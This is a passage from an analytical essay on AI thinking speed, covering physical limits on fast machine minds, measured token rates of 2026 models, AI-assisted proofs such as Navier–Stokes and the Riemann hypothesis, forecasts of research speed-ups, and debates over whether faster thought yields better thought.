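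Harms also concedes that the brain is far more powerful and more energy-efficient than any current AI system. He accepts that a machine that imitates neurons quickly won't necessarily finish each thought quickly, because it might use its extra speed to think more deeply in the same time.

Erdil had already granted that AIs can think faster than humans. He objected to the factor of ten million and to the claim that the speed would come from a faster clock. In the discussion under his post, one opponent agreed that dividing a clock rate by a firing rate is the wrong calculation, but still expected future AIs to think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than people. Erdil replied that if something like this happened, the cause would be throughput or better software.

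Erdil prefers to compare minds by how much arithmetic they do. A forward pass of a leading model at the time took between 100 billion and a trillion operations, so by his estimate the brain has enough capacity to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that the models of the day didn't think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. But in a brain, as in a cluster of GPUs, greater capacity doesn't mean greater serial speed. Neurons fire at most 200 times a second, so if they had to carry out Erdil's 200 multiplications one after another, a single token would take a full second, even at one spike per multiplication. His comparison suggests that a brain does as much work as a large chip, but doesn't show that it could do the chip's work as quickly.

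### Energy and heat

A human brain uses about 20 watts. Suppose that a machine runs the same computation a million times faster and spends the same energy on each operation:

20 watts × 1,000,000 = 20 megawatts

A year of thinking takes about 175 kilowatt-hours whether it runs at human speed or a million times faster, and at household prices that is cheap. But the faster machine uses it all in 31.6 seconds, so it needs a power supply and a cooling system that can handle about 20 megawatts. Carrying the heat away with water that warms by 50 degrees would take a flow of nearly 100 litres a second. If silicon also needs 35 times the brain's energy per operation, as Erdil's figures imply, the machine draws 700 megawatts, about as much as a large power station produces.

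Engineers might bring these numbers down, depending on how wasteful the brain is. In a passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky says that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, the least energy that physics allows for a computation at a given temperature. At that limit, a machine could do the brain's computation a million times faster on about 40 watts.

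Cannell thinks this badly misjudges the brain. He argues that a synapse does something close to a multiplication, which takes far more energy than flipping a switch, even in the best possible device. Long-distance wiring also uses energy. He regards the brain as near the practical limit for conventional computing, and points out that chip makers are running out of room to shrink their circuits while the brain is still more efficient. Others on LessWrong dispute his physics, but if he is right, 20 megawatts is close to the least that a conventional machine could use.

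Several of Cannell's readers thought that the brain's efficiency hardly mattered. One commenter wrote that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory, using the output of a power station. Another said Cannell himself had accepted that energy wouldn't tightly constrain the first human-level AI. Both are probably right about how much thinking a factory could do, but its size is itself a problem for the speed of a single mind.

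### Distance and the speed of light

Signals take between 1 and 10 milliseconds to cross a human brain, depending on the nerve fibre. In a machine that does everything a million times faster, they have to cross in 1 to 10 nanoseconds. Light travels only 0.3 to 3 metres in that time, and nothing travels faster, so the machine has to be about that small. The same sum for any speed-up is:

largest width = speed of light × time to cross a brain ÷ speed-up factor

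| Speed-up factor | Power at the brain's energy per operation | Power at 35 times that energy | Largest width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 kilowatts | 700 kilowatts | 300 metres to 3 kilometres |
| 10,000 | 200 kilowatts | 7 megawatts | 30 to 300 metres |
| 100,000 | 2 megawatts | 70 megawatts | 3 to 30 metres |
| 1,000,000 | 20 megawatts | 700 megawatts | 0.3 to 3 metres |

A brain that filled a factory 300 metres long could run 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than a human brain, but not a million times faster, if its parts communicate across the whole building as often as the parts of a human brain communicate across the brain.

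Erdil argued over this limit with a commenter who works on AI chips. The engineer proposed giving every weight in a model its own multiply-accumulate unit, a circuit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. An H100 has the equivalent of about 560,000 such units, so GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that the engineer put at 175 billion weights, would need the silicon of about 310,000 H100s. Each layer would then run at the chip's clock speed, between one and two million times faster than a brain whose circuits run at one or two kilohertz.

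Erdil considered a machine with a million billion units, a common estimate for the number of synapses in a brain. It would cover about two square kilometres. Light crosses a kilometre about 300,000 times a second, so a clock synchronising the whole surface could tick no faster than 300 kHz, 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. If signals had to cross more than once per tick, the clock would have to be slower still. Erdil also repeated that each layer must wait for the one before it to finish.

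The engineer answered that such a machine would consist of perhaps 10,000 chips joined by optical links, with each cluster of chips computing a single layer. Nobody would build it as one chip with one clock. Another commenter added that the clock can stay fast if signals between distant regions take more ticks to arrive. Erdil asked whether that wouldn't have much the same effect on the time per token as slowing the clock.

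Separate clocks remove Erdil's limit on the clock, but distance still limits signals that have to cross the whole machine. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel a kilometre, however the clocks are arranged. Separate clocks help when most signals travel only a short way, for instance from one layer to the next, and a well-designed machine would keep such layers close together.

In a later comment the engineer estimated the clock rate needed for a millionfold speed-up. A person reacts to something they see in about 0.3 seconds. Subtracting the time for nerve signals left 187 milliseconds for thinking, enough for 187 layers of neurons at a thousand steps a second. A machine a million times faster would have 187 nanoseconds for the same layers. At ten ticks per layer, it would need a 10 GHz clock, which is faster than the record. The engineer reduced this to 6.25 GHz by assuming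 only a metre of cable in total and giving the layers the time saved on nerve signals.

A metre of cable is very short for a machine of this size. If it used the silicon of 310,000 H100s, the chips would cover about 310 square metres laid flat, and at 700 watts each they would draw about 217 megawatts. Purpose-built circuits would need less silicon and power. Spreading the chips out makes them easier to cool but means signals have further to travel. At the power density of Max H's desktop processor, hardware drawing 20 megawatts would fit in a cube 27 centimetres wide, which light could cross in a nanosecond, but the cube would be solid chip with no room for coolant.

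*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, treats such difficulties as engineering problems. It quotes the programmer John Carmack, who imagines a tightly packed machine giving off a gigawatt in a swimming pool of circulating coolant. The essay also lists its own ways to save time, such as faster clocks, chips with a model's weights permanently wired in, and ways to shorten the chain, such as merging several layers into one or training a model to reach an answer in a few forward passes. Together, the essay suggests, these might cut a programming task that takes a fast system 1.5 seconds to 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speed-up. That is a guess, and one way it could fail is that, as Erdil notes, a model with fewer layers runs faster but tends to give worse answers.

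Physics allows a machine mind to think thousands of times faster than a person, and perhaps faster still. But you can't tell how fast an AI thinks from the clock rate of its chips. The owner of a faster mind also has to pay for more electricity, more cooling, and chips that sit idle most of the time. The engineer who designed a machine to think a million times faster than humans didn't expect anyone to build it, because the same silicon and electricity earn far more in slower systems that many users share.

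## How fast AI systems work today

Anyone can time an AI system directly instead of estimating its speed from chips or neurons. The usual measure is output speed, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* defines as the tokens a user receives per second once the model has started to write. The relevant speed is that of a single request, not a company's total throughput.

### What a user can buy

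In 2026, leading models generated roughly 60 to 80 tokens a second in ordinary service. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Opus 4.7 Fast Mode Guide* gives about 61 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and a median of 65.8 for comparable models. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek does. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* lists 78.1 tokens a second for the August version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. Users also wait for the first token, which takes nearly 11 seconds with Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting.

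Some companies sell extra speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the usual output speed from the same model, with no change in its abilities. That would bring Opus 4.7 to about 150 tokens a second. According to claudefa.st's *Fast mode*, the price fell from six times the standard rate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to twice the standard rate for Opus 4.8 in May.

Different hardware gives a larger gain. The chip maker Cerebras turns an entire silicon wafer into one chip instead of cutting it into many, which removes much of the delay in fetching weights from memory. Cerebras (2026) announced in August that it was running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of unpublished size, at up to 750 tokens a second in a preview. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports that the company ran Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second.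 OpenAI has since designed its own chip, and SemiAnalysis reports that it runs DeepSeek R1, a model with about 670 billion weights, at over 700 tokens a second for a single user.

The fastest service, from the start-up Taalas, is also the least flexible. Each chip has one model's weights fixed in the silicon, so a customer who wants another model needs another chip. Taalas measured its first chip at over 17,000 tokens a second for one user, or about one token every 59 microseconds. The chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 with eight billion weights, which Taalas compressed heavily to fit. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) reports 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second on typical questions in an independent trial. When asked for a 100-page book on the meaning of life, the chip produced a 14-chapter outline in 0.064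 seconds.

The small model accounts for only part of Taalas's lead. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* puts the same model at about 2,000 tokens a second on Cerebras's hardware and 600 on chips from Groq, another specialist. A larger model can also run faster than a smaller one. In insideHPC's *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model* (2025), Cerebras claimed 3,000 tokens a second for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is faster than its figure for the eight-billion-weight Llama. The larger model uses only about five billion of its 120 billion weights for each token, so it needs less computation.

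### How fast people handle words

Adults read silently at about 240 words a minute, speak at about 150 and type at about 50. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 5.3 tokens a second for reading, 3.3 for speaking and 1.1 for typing. These rates measure how fast people take in or produce words, and people may well think faster than they talk.

There is no agreed figure for the speed of human thought itself, so forecasters have had to choose one. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed. This implies that humans think at ten words a second, or about 13 tokens, which is close to Cannell's estimate of ten tokens a second.

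| Model and service | Weights | Tokens per second | Times speaking speed | Times ten words a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, ordinary | Unpublished | 61 | 18 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ordinary | 1.6 trillion | 78 | 23 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, fast mode | Unpublished | Up to 150 | 45 | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's chip | 670 billion | 700 | 210 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wafer-scale chips | Unpublished | Up to 750 | 225 | 56 |
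| Kimi K2.6, wafer-scale chips | 1 trillion | 981 | 290 | 74 |
| gpt-oss-120b, wafer-scale chips | 120 billion | 3,000 | 900 | 225 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weights fixed in silicon | 8 billion | 17,000 | 5,100 | 1,275 |

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, measures human speed in another way, by how much information a person's actions carry per second. The unit is the bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other skilled activities, including solving Rubik's cubes and playing video games.

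By this estimate, a token of about four characters carries about four bits, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes at about 300 bits a second, some thirty times the human rate. But Zheng and Meister's human rate of ten bits a second is a good measure only of how fast people act. The senses take in something like a billion bits a second, and the brain does a lot with that input that never shows up in what a person types, so the rate is a poor measure of how much thinking lies behind each action.

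### Why tokens per second isn't speed of thought

A language model doesn't go through the same mental steps as a person and may need many more or far fewer, so its output speed alone doesn't give a speed-up factor. Leaving aside time spent waiting for other programs, what a user experiences is:

time for a task = tokens needed ÷ tokens per second

Suppose a problem takes a person an hour, and a model writes 60 tokens a second. If the model needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it finishes in about five and a half minutes, roughly eleven times faster than the person. If it needs 200,000, it takes 56 minutes and is hardly faster.

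Token counts vary between models that perform equally well. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of coding tasks while using fewer tokens than any other agent in the index. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code compiler.) If the two models had generated tokens at the same speed, Astra would have finished sooner. Software can therefore help an AI finish a job sooner without generating more tokens per second, and a model that uses more tokens than it needs can lose the time saved by a fast chip.

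### Elapsed time on whole tasks

Timing a complete task avoids comparing individual steps, but the result also depends on how capable the system is and how many copies are working. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would previously have taken him weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. If "weeks" means two to four working weeks, the work went ten to twenty times faster. This is one person's estimate, and it is for a person and a model working together.

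Larger projects usually involve many agents. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript runtime Bun, reported in July 2026 that AI had helped port its codebase in 11 days. A port is easier to check than most software because the new version should pass the same tests as the old one. But the 11 days are Sumner's own figure, and elapsed time alone doesn't show how much of the speed came from fast agents and how much from using many of them.

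Token counts help to separate the two in a project that Anthropic ran in August. A team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agents worked in parallel and largely on their own for eleven days, and Anthropic reports that people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents used about six billion output tokens. That is an average of about 6,300 tokens a second, roughly what a hundred agents produce at ordinary speed. Lean accepted the proof, and a separate program confirmed that it proved the right theorem. Andrew Wiles had found the argument in the 1990s, so the agents' job was to fill in and check the details.

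#### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

OpenAI's best-known result was a new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that agents running on an unreleased model found such a breakdown about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

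The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and the work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens. If all 10,000 ran throughout, then:

130,000,000,000 tokens ÷ (10,000 agents × 316,800 seconds) ≈ 41 tokens a second

Each agent thus wrote at about the speed of an ordinary chatbot, or slower. A person thinking at ten words a second would need about 270 hours to get through one agent's share, roughly three times as long as the agent took. The other factor, 10,000, was the number of agents. Together they produced the equivalent of about 1,350 working years of human thought, as much as 34 specialists might do in forty-year careers. Their output would have cost $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens.

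OpenAI's staff also helped the agents. They gave different groups different versions of the question, moved agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, passed useful ideas between groups, and switched to a better-trained model partway through.

Lean accepts the proof, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in October that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

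Other results came from far fewer agents. OpenAI says nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. Another OpenAI model, using 64 agents, took just under an hour to prove the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about fifty years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The mathematician Thomas Bloom praised that proof, though it had not yet been fully checked. He thought people could have found it in the 1980s, and suspected that they gave up when the obvious approach failed, while the AI kept trying small variations.

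Dividing the age of a problem by the time the machines took doesn't show how much faster they are than people. Ninety years divided by 88 hours is about 9,000, but the ninety years include all the time when nobody was working on Navier–Stokes, and nobody knows how much longer people would have needed. Announcements also leave out most failures. OpenAI said in October that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems, using on average the computing power of about three hours' reasoning with its public models. OpenAI had given them 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), and only 127 of the solutions came with Lean code.

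#### The proofs of November 2026

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

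The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Experts in the language checked it within a day, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that most Lean projects build on.) Several independently written checking programs also accepted the proof, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo found no errors in his own checks. However, the readable account described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved, and readers have to rely on the Lean code for those. People can therefore be confident that the theorem is true without yet understanding why. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize.

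Producing 17 million lines in six weeks means writing almost five lines a second, day and night. No typist could do that, but a handful of copies of a model could at ordinary speed. Writing out the final version was presumably a small part of the work, and Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing power the project used. Without that figure, or the number of agents, we can't calculate a speed-up factor from the six weeks. Lines of code aren't a good measure either, because Luke Sernau and collaborators soon produced a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length.

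Alessandro Maria Masullo has been working without AI on a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in a manuscript of 940 pages. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has many problems. If it turns out to be right, AI will have beaten people to a proof by months or a few years.

The same month, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University presented a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different, as the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Lean accepts both proofs, but it can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement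 as written in code. Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its coded statements match the mathematical claims.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes another well-known statistic, a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task that the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take an expert 16 hours. Its horizon would be the same whether it needed twenty minutes or two days for one of those tasks, so the statistic doesn't measure speed, although people sometimes assume it does.

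A longer horizon therefore means a model can handle bigger jobs. It may also suggest that the model can work through more steps without losing track of the task. This matters for the speed-up argument because a fast mind that loses track after an hour's worth of work can't do a subjective year of research. But doubling a model's horizon doesn't double its speed, and running the model on a chip twice as fast doesn't change its horizon.

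### The factors forecasters use

Forecasters who expect AI to transform research within a few years assume speed-ups of tens or hundreds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies would soon be able to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He then suggested giving up most of the copies to make the rest faster. His calculation uses Steinhardt's rule that an operator who gives up *k*³ copies of a model can run one copy *k*² times faster. Aschenbrenner took *k* to be about five and supposed that the models already worked at about five times human speed:

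copies: 100 million ÷ 5³ = 800,000

speed: 5 × 5² = 125 times human speed

He rounded these to a million researchers at 100 times human speed. Each copy gets 25 times faster, but the number of copies falls 125-fold, so the total amount of thinking drops to a fifth. Some readers miss that running the copies faster means running fewer of them. A set of online notes, also titled *Situational Awareness*, credits him with 100 million researchers at 100 times human speed, which is a hundred times as much thinking as he claimed.

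In the AI 2027 scenario, 330,000 copies of an AI researcher work at 57 times human speed in October 2027. At that speed, a subjective year takes a little over six days. AI 2027 projects that by the end of that year a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power. The extra computing power thus goes into running more copies, while the speed falls slightly.

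AI systems already run at that speed by the scenario's measure, which puts human thought at ten words a second. In August 2026, Cerebras was running GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second, which is about 560 words a second, or 56 times human speed. Ordinary service runs at about five times human speed, which matches Aschenbrenner's starting point. The scenario also assumes that the AI researchers are better than any human one, and that there is enough computing power to run hundreds of thousands of them at that speed.

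Neither forecast needs a million-fold speed-up, because both are about AI research, which happens mostly inside computers, and both expect it to accelerate by far less than that. Aschenbrenner predicts a decade of algorithmic progress within a year, a tenfold speed-up. A million automated researchers thinking 100 times faster than people could lose nine tenths of their speed advantage to waiting and still achieve that.

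One objection is that AI research also takes computing power, which thinking faster doesn't provide. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the scenario's answer that about half of the progress since 2020 has come from algorithms that get more out of the same computers, and that smarter researchers could find more of them. Sceptics reply that finding such algorithms takes experiments, which also need computing power.

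## Whether faster thinking is better thinking

In his 1993 talk, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He plainly expected they wouldn't. He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, but then the improvement would come from the rewiring.

Vinge also guessed that a fast human-like mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed would be more than 57,000 years to the mind itself, so it would still have a long time to think. But his example of a sped-up dog raises a problem for the third step of the speed-up argument, which says that faster thought solves more problems, and harder ones. A fast dog would presumably do more of what dogs already do, and it is unclear why a fast human would be different.

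### Discoveries that have to come in order

One reply is that humans get a lot done in a thousand years. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first. He allows for a little genetic change, but thinks the main difference is time for events to happen one after another, which he calls "serial causal depth". Nobody could invent the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, or invent the transistor before someone had discovered electricity.

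Computers can carry out far longer chains of steps than people can, where each step depends on the one before. If humans had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would be about a trillion remarks long. Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary processor from 2013 can do about a hundred trillion operations in a row in a day, though he admits that a multiplication is much simpler than a remark.

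Adding more people doesn't lengthen the chain. Yudkowsky points out that the chip maker Intel could have afforded to hire twice as many researchers, and takes its decision not to as a sign that its best discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. He also describes a chess game from 1999 in which Garry Kasparov played against the rest of the world over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and young chess stars coordinated the effort. The crowd played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. (He was reading the crowd's discussion forum during the game, which Yudkowsky concedes weakens the example a good deal.)

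The thousand years of human history are better evidence for the value of speed than the dog example is against it, because they show that minds of much the same kind can achieve far more given enough time. But they don't isolate the effect of thinking time. The same centuries also brought many more people, better instruments and a vast number of experiments, none of which an isolated fast mind would have.

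Yudkowsky thought better algorithms would matter more to an intelligence explosion than faster hardware, which he didn't expect to be an important continuing cause. The first human-designed AI would probably take far more steps than necessary to complete each thought, so removing the extra steps could make it much faster on the same chips, perhaps all at once.

### Whether a human-level mind can think anything

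Humans might differ from dogs because they have crossed a threshold of intelligence. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan used this idea in his novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), where Yudkowsky finds a "General Intelligence Theorem", which holds that once a mind reaches the human level, it can think about anything thinkable. In the novel's future, human-level minds run on fast computers, but nobody has built a superintelligence because no higher kind of mind is possible.

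Egan defends a similar view outside his fiction. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he starts from Turing completeness, the principle that any computer able to do a few basic operations can be programmed to do every calculation that any other computer can. His 1988 Amiga could have done anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had been willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that minds are much the same, and that humans could understand whatever aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation had to tell them, given "enough patience, and a very large notebook".

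If Egan is right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence can't exist, and a machine can surpass a person only by being faster or remembering more. That would make speed more important, since a fast mind has plenty of patience.

Yudkowsky replies that someone can carry out the steps of a computation without understanding it. He says some people probably can't learn linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) however hard they try. Suppose such a person is immortal, never gets bored and has an endless paper tape. They could simulate, one step at a time, the mathematician John von Neumann solving a problem in linear algebra. The right answer would appear on the tape, but the person's own brain would be no better suited to linear algebra than before. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse would also pass Egan's test, because most complex systems can carry out any computation in principle,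 so passing the test doesn't show what humans can understand.

This resembles a common reply to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that following rules isn't understanding. The reply is that the man may not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. In the LessWrong discussion *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible*, one contributor accepts that a person with enough time, paper and pencils could execute any program, but wouldn't claim to understand everything the program was doing.

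Erdil estimates that in early 2024 a leading language model did between 100 billion and a trillion operations for each token, a piece of a word. A person working through these in Egan's notebook at one operation a second would need between 3,200 and 32,000 years to produce a single token. A person thinking a million times faster would need between 28 hours and 12 days, but doing the calculation would give them no better idea why the model chose that token.

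Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the same objection using an ant. An ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks might in some sense understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. It's also unclear who would have taught the ant to use them.

Still, people use notebooks to invent concepts as well as to follow instructions. They have invented zero, negative numbers and calculus, and later students learn in months what took centuries to work out. A commenter on Egan's interview points out that Einstein could explain his ideas to other people, and that a slightly cleverer alien could presumably explain its own to Einstein. Vinge's dog is a poor model of a fast human mind, which could keep inventing concepts in a way that a fast dog could not.

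It doesn't follow that humans could invent every concept they might need. Yudkowsky says that a mind able to rewrite its own source code to represent each new problem in a suitable way would be much more general than ours. He readily believes that humans have crossed some important threshold, but he is less willing to believe that such a young species is already 99% of the way over it, rather than 10% or 0.03%. In favor of Egan's view, Yudkowsky grants that people seem able to grasp every future technology they can now imagine. He doesn't consider this strong evidence, since presumably nobody can imagine a technology they are unable to grasp.

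### What a million times more thinking buys

Suppose that a mind already has the concepts and the method it needs, and is limited only by the amount of work. If it ran a million times faster, it could solve a larger problem in the same time, but how much larger depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem.

If the work needed to solve a problem grows as some power *p* of the problem's size, a mind that thinks a million times faster can solve problems 1,000,000^(1/*p*) times larger in the same time. If the work instead doubles with each unit of size, the mind can solve problems about 20 units larger, since log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20.

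| How the work grows | Example | Gain from a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | Reading a pile of documents | 1,000,000 times larger |
| With the square of size | Comparing every document with every other | 1,000 times larger |
| With the cube of size | Solving a set of equations by the standard method | 100 times larger |
| Doubles with each added unit | Trying every setting of a row of on/off switches | About 20 units larger |

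With a million-fold speed-up, someone who had time to try every setting of 40 switches could try every setting of 60, but 1,000 switches would still have far too many settings to try. A million copies working at ordinary speed would do just as well, because each could try a different share of the settings.

The work can grow even faster than this. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Someone who could check every possible route through 15 cities could, with a millionfold speed-up, check every route through 19. Yet Gwern reports that people have found the exact shortest route for up to 85,900 cities. They used methods that rule out enormous numbers of routes without checking them, and no conceivable increase in speed could have replaced those methods.

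### Naam's argument and Gwern's reply

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer, argues against a sudden intelligence explosion in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* because most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. His main example is chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since chemists began using computers in the 1950s, but modelling molecules is still hard. The exact equations are impractical to solve for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest and crudest approximations take work that grows with the square of the number of particles.

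Naam then supposes, by analogy, that designing intelligence is also a problem whose difficulty grows with the square. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only about 40% more intelligent than itself, because the square root of two is about 1.41. That successor could manage a further improvement of 19%, and each later one would manage less:

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/4) × 2^(1/8) × … = 2

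No later generation is more than twice as intelligent as the first AI. Naam concludes that an explosion requires the difficulty to grow in proportion to the intelligence, or very nearly so.

Gwern quotes an earlier version in which the new AI was only 70% as intelligent as its designer. That figure also comes from the square root of two, since 1.41 is about 70% of 2, but it measures the new AI's intelligence against the original team's. Gwern objects that the result makes no sense, because an AI could copy itself with almost no effort and get a successor 100% as intelligent. The later version avoids this objection.

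The conclusion still depends on an exponent that Naam borrowed from chemistry. Nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing a mind grows, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence. *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014) compares the whole question to the Drake equation for the number of alien civilisations, whose probabilities nobody knows well enough to get an answer.

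Gwern replies more broadly that such scaling laws are a poor guide to what a machine could do in practice. They usually describe the worst case or an exact solution, and people rarely need either. For instance, an approximate route through 1,904,711 places around the world is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Naam had given protein folding as an example of a hard problem, and Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins without solving the physics exactly. Naam had already warned, though, that an approximate answer may be wrong, which would matter if an AI were redesigning itself. For some problems, such as finding a password, an approximation is useless.

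The laws also leave out constant factors, the computer science term for everything about speed that doesn't depend on the size of the problem. Better code or specialised chips can make one machine thousands of times faster than another under the same scaling law. A millionfold speed-up is also a constant factor, and the table above shows that it helps very little on the hardest problems. Gwern adds that a powerful AI needn't be limited to a fixed amount of hardware, as Naam's second post on the subject assumed it would be, but the table's limits apply to extra hardware too.

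Gwern's best point, I think many readers will find, concerns contests.

 

A machine that thinks only slightly better than its rivals could beat them nearly every time. A chess player who chooses each move slightly better can take the whole prize, just as a horse can by finishing a fraction of a second ahead. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2,882 with the 3,358 of Komodo, a leading program in 2016. At those ratings, Komodo would be expected to win about 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches.

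That reply works better for business, war and chess than for science. A company only needs to plan its deliveries better than its competitors, but a disease doesn't become easier to cure because one laboratory is ahead of the others.

### What chess programs gain from more time

Chess gives the clearest measurements of how much extra thinking time helps, because a program can play against a copy of itself that has less time. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, where a 70-point lead means an expected score of about 60% (counting a draw as half a win) and a 400-point lead means about 91%.

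*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) kept a program's neural network fixed and changed only the number of visits, or times it could examine possible lines of play before each move. Against the same opponent, the program scored 32% with 200 visits, 54% with 400, 66% with 1,000 and 75% with 1,600. Over most of that range, each doubling added about 81 Elo points. Increasing the visits from 600 to 10,000 changed the program's chosen move in 28% of positions.

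*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports a similar figure for chess programs, which rose from novice level to a rating of 3,547 between 1957 and 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 per doubling. Programmers also improved their methods over those years, so computing power may not account for the whole gain. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had estimated a gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

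The gain from each doubling of speed shrinks as a chess program gets more time to think. If it stayed at 73 points, a millionfold speed-up, which is almost exactly twenty doublings, would add about 1,450 points, roughly the gap between an ordinary club player and Carlsen at his peak. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment in which the program Stockfish 8 plays a game in 90 seconds against a copy that has 45, with further matches at shorter and shorter times. People who run such tests report gains of around 300 points per doubling when a program has very little time, falling to around 30 after about ten doublings. If so, the next ten doublings would add fewer than 300 points altogether.

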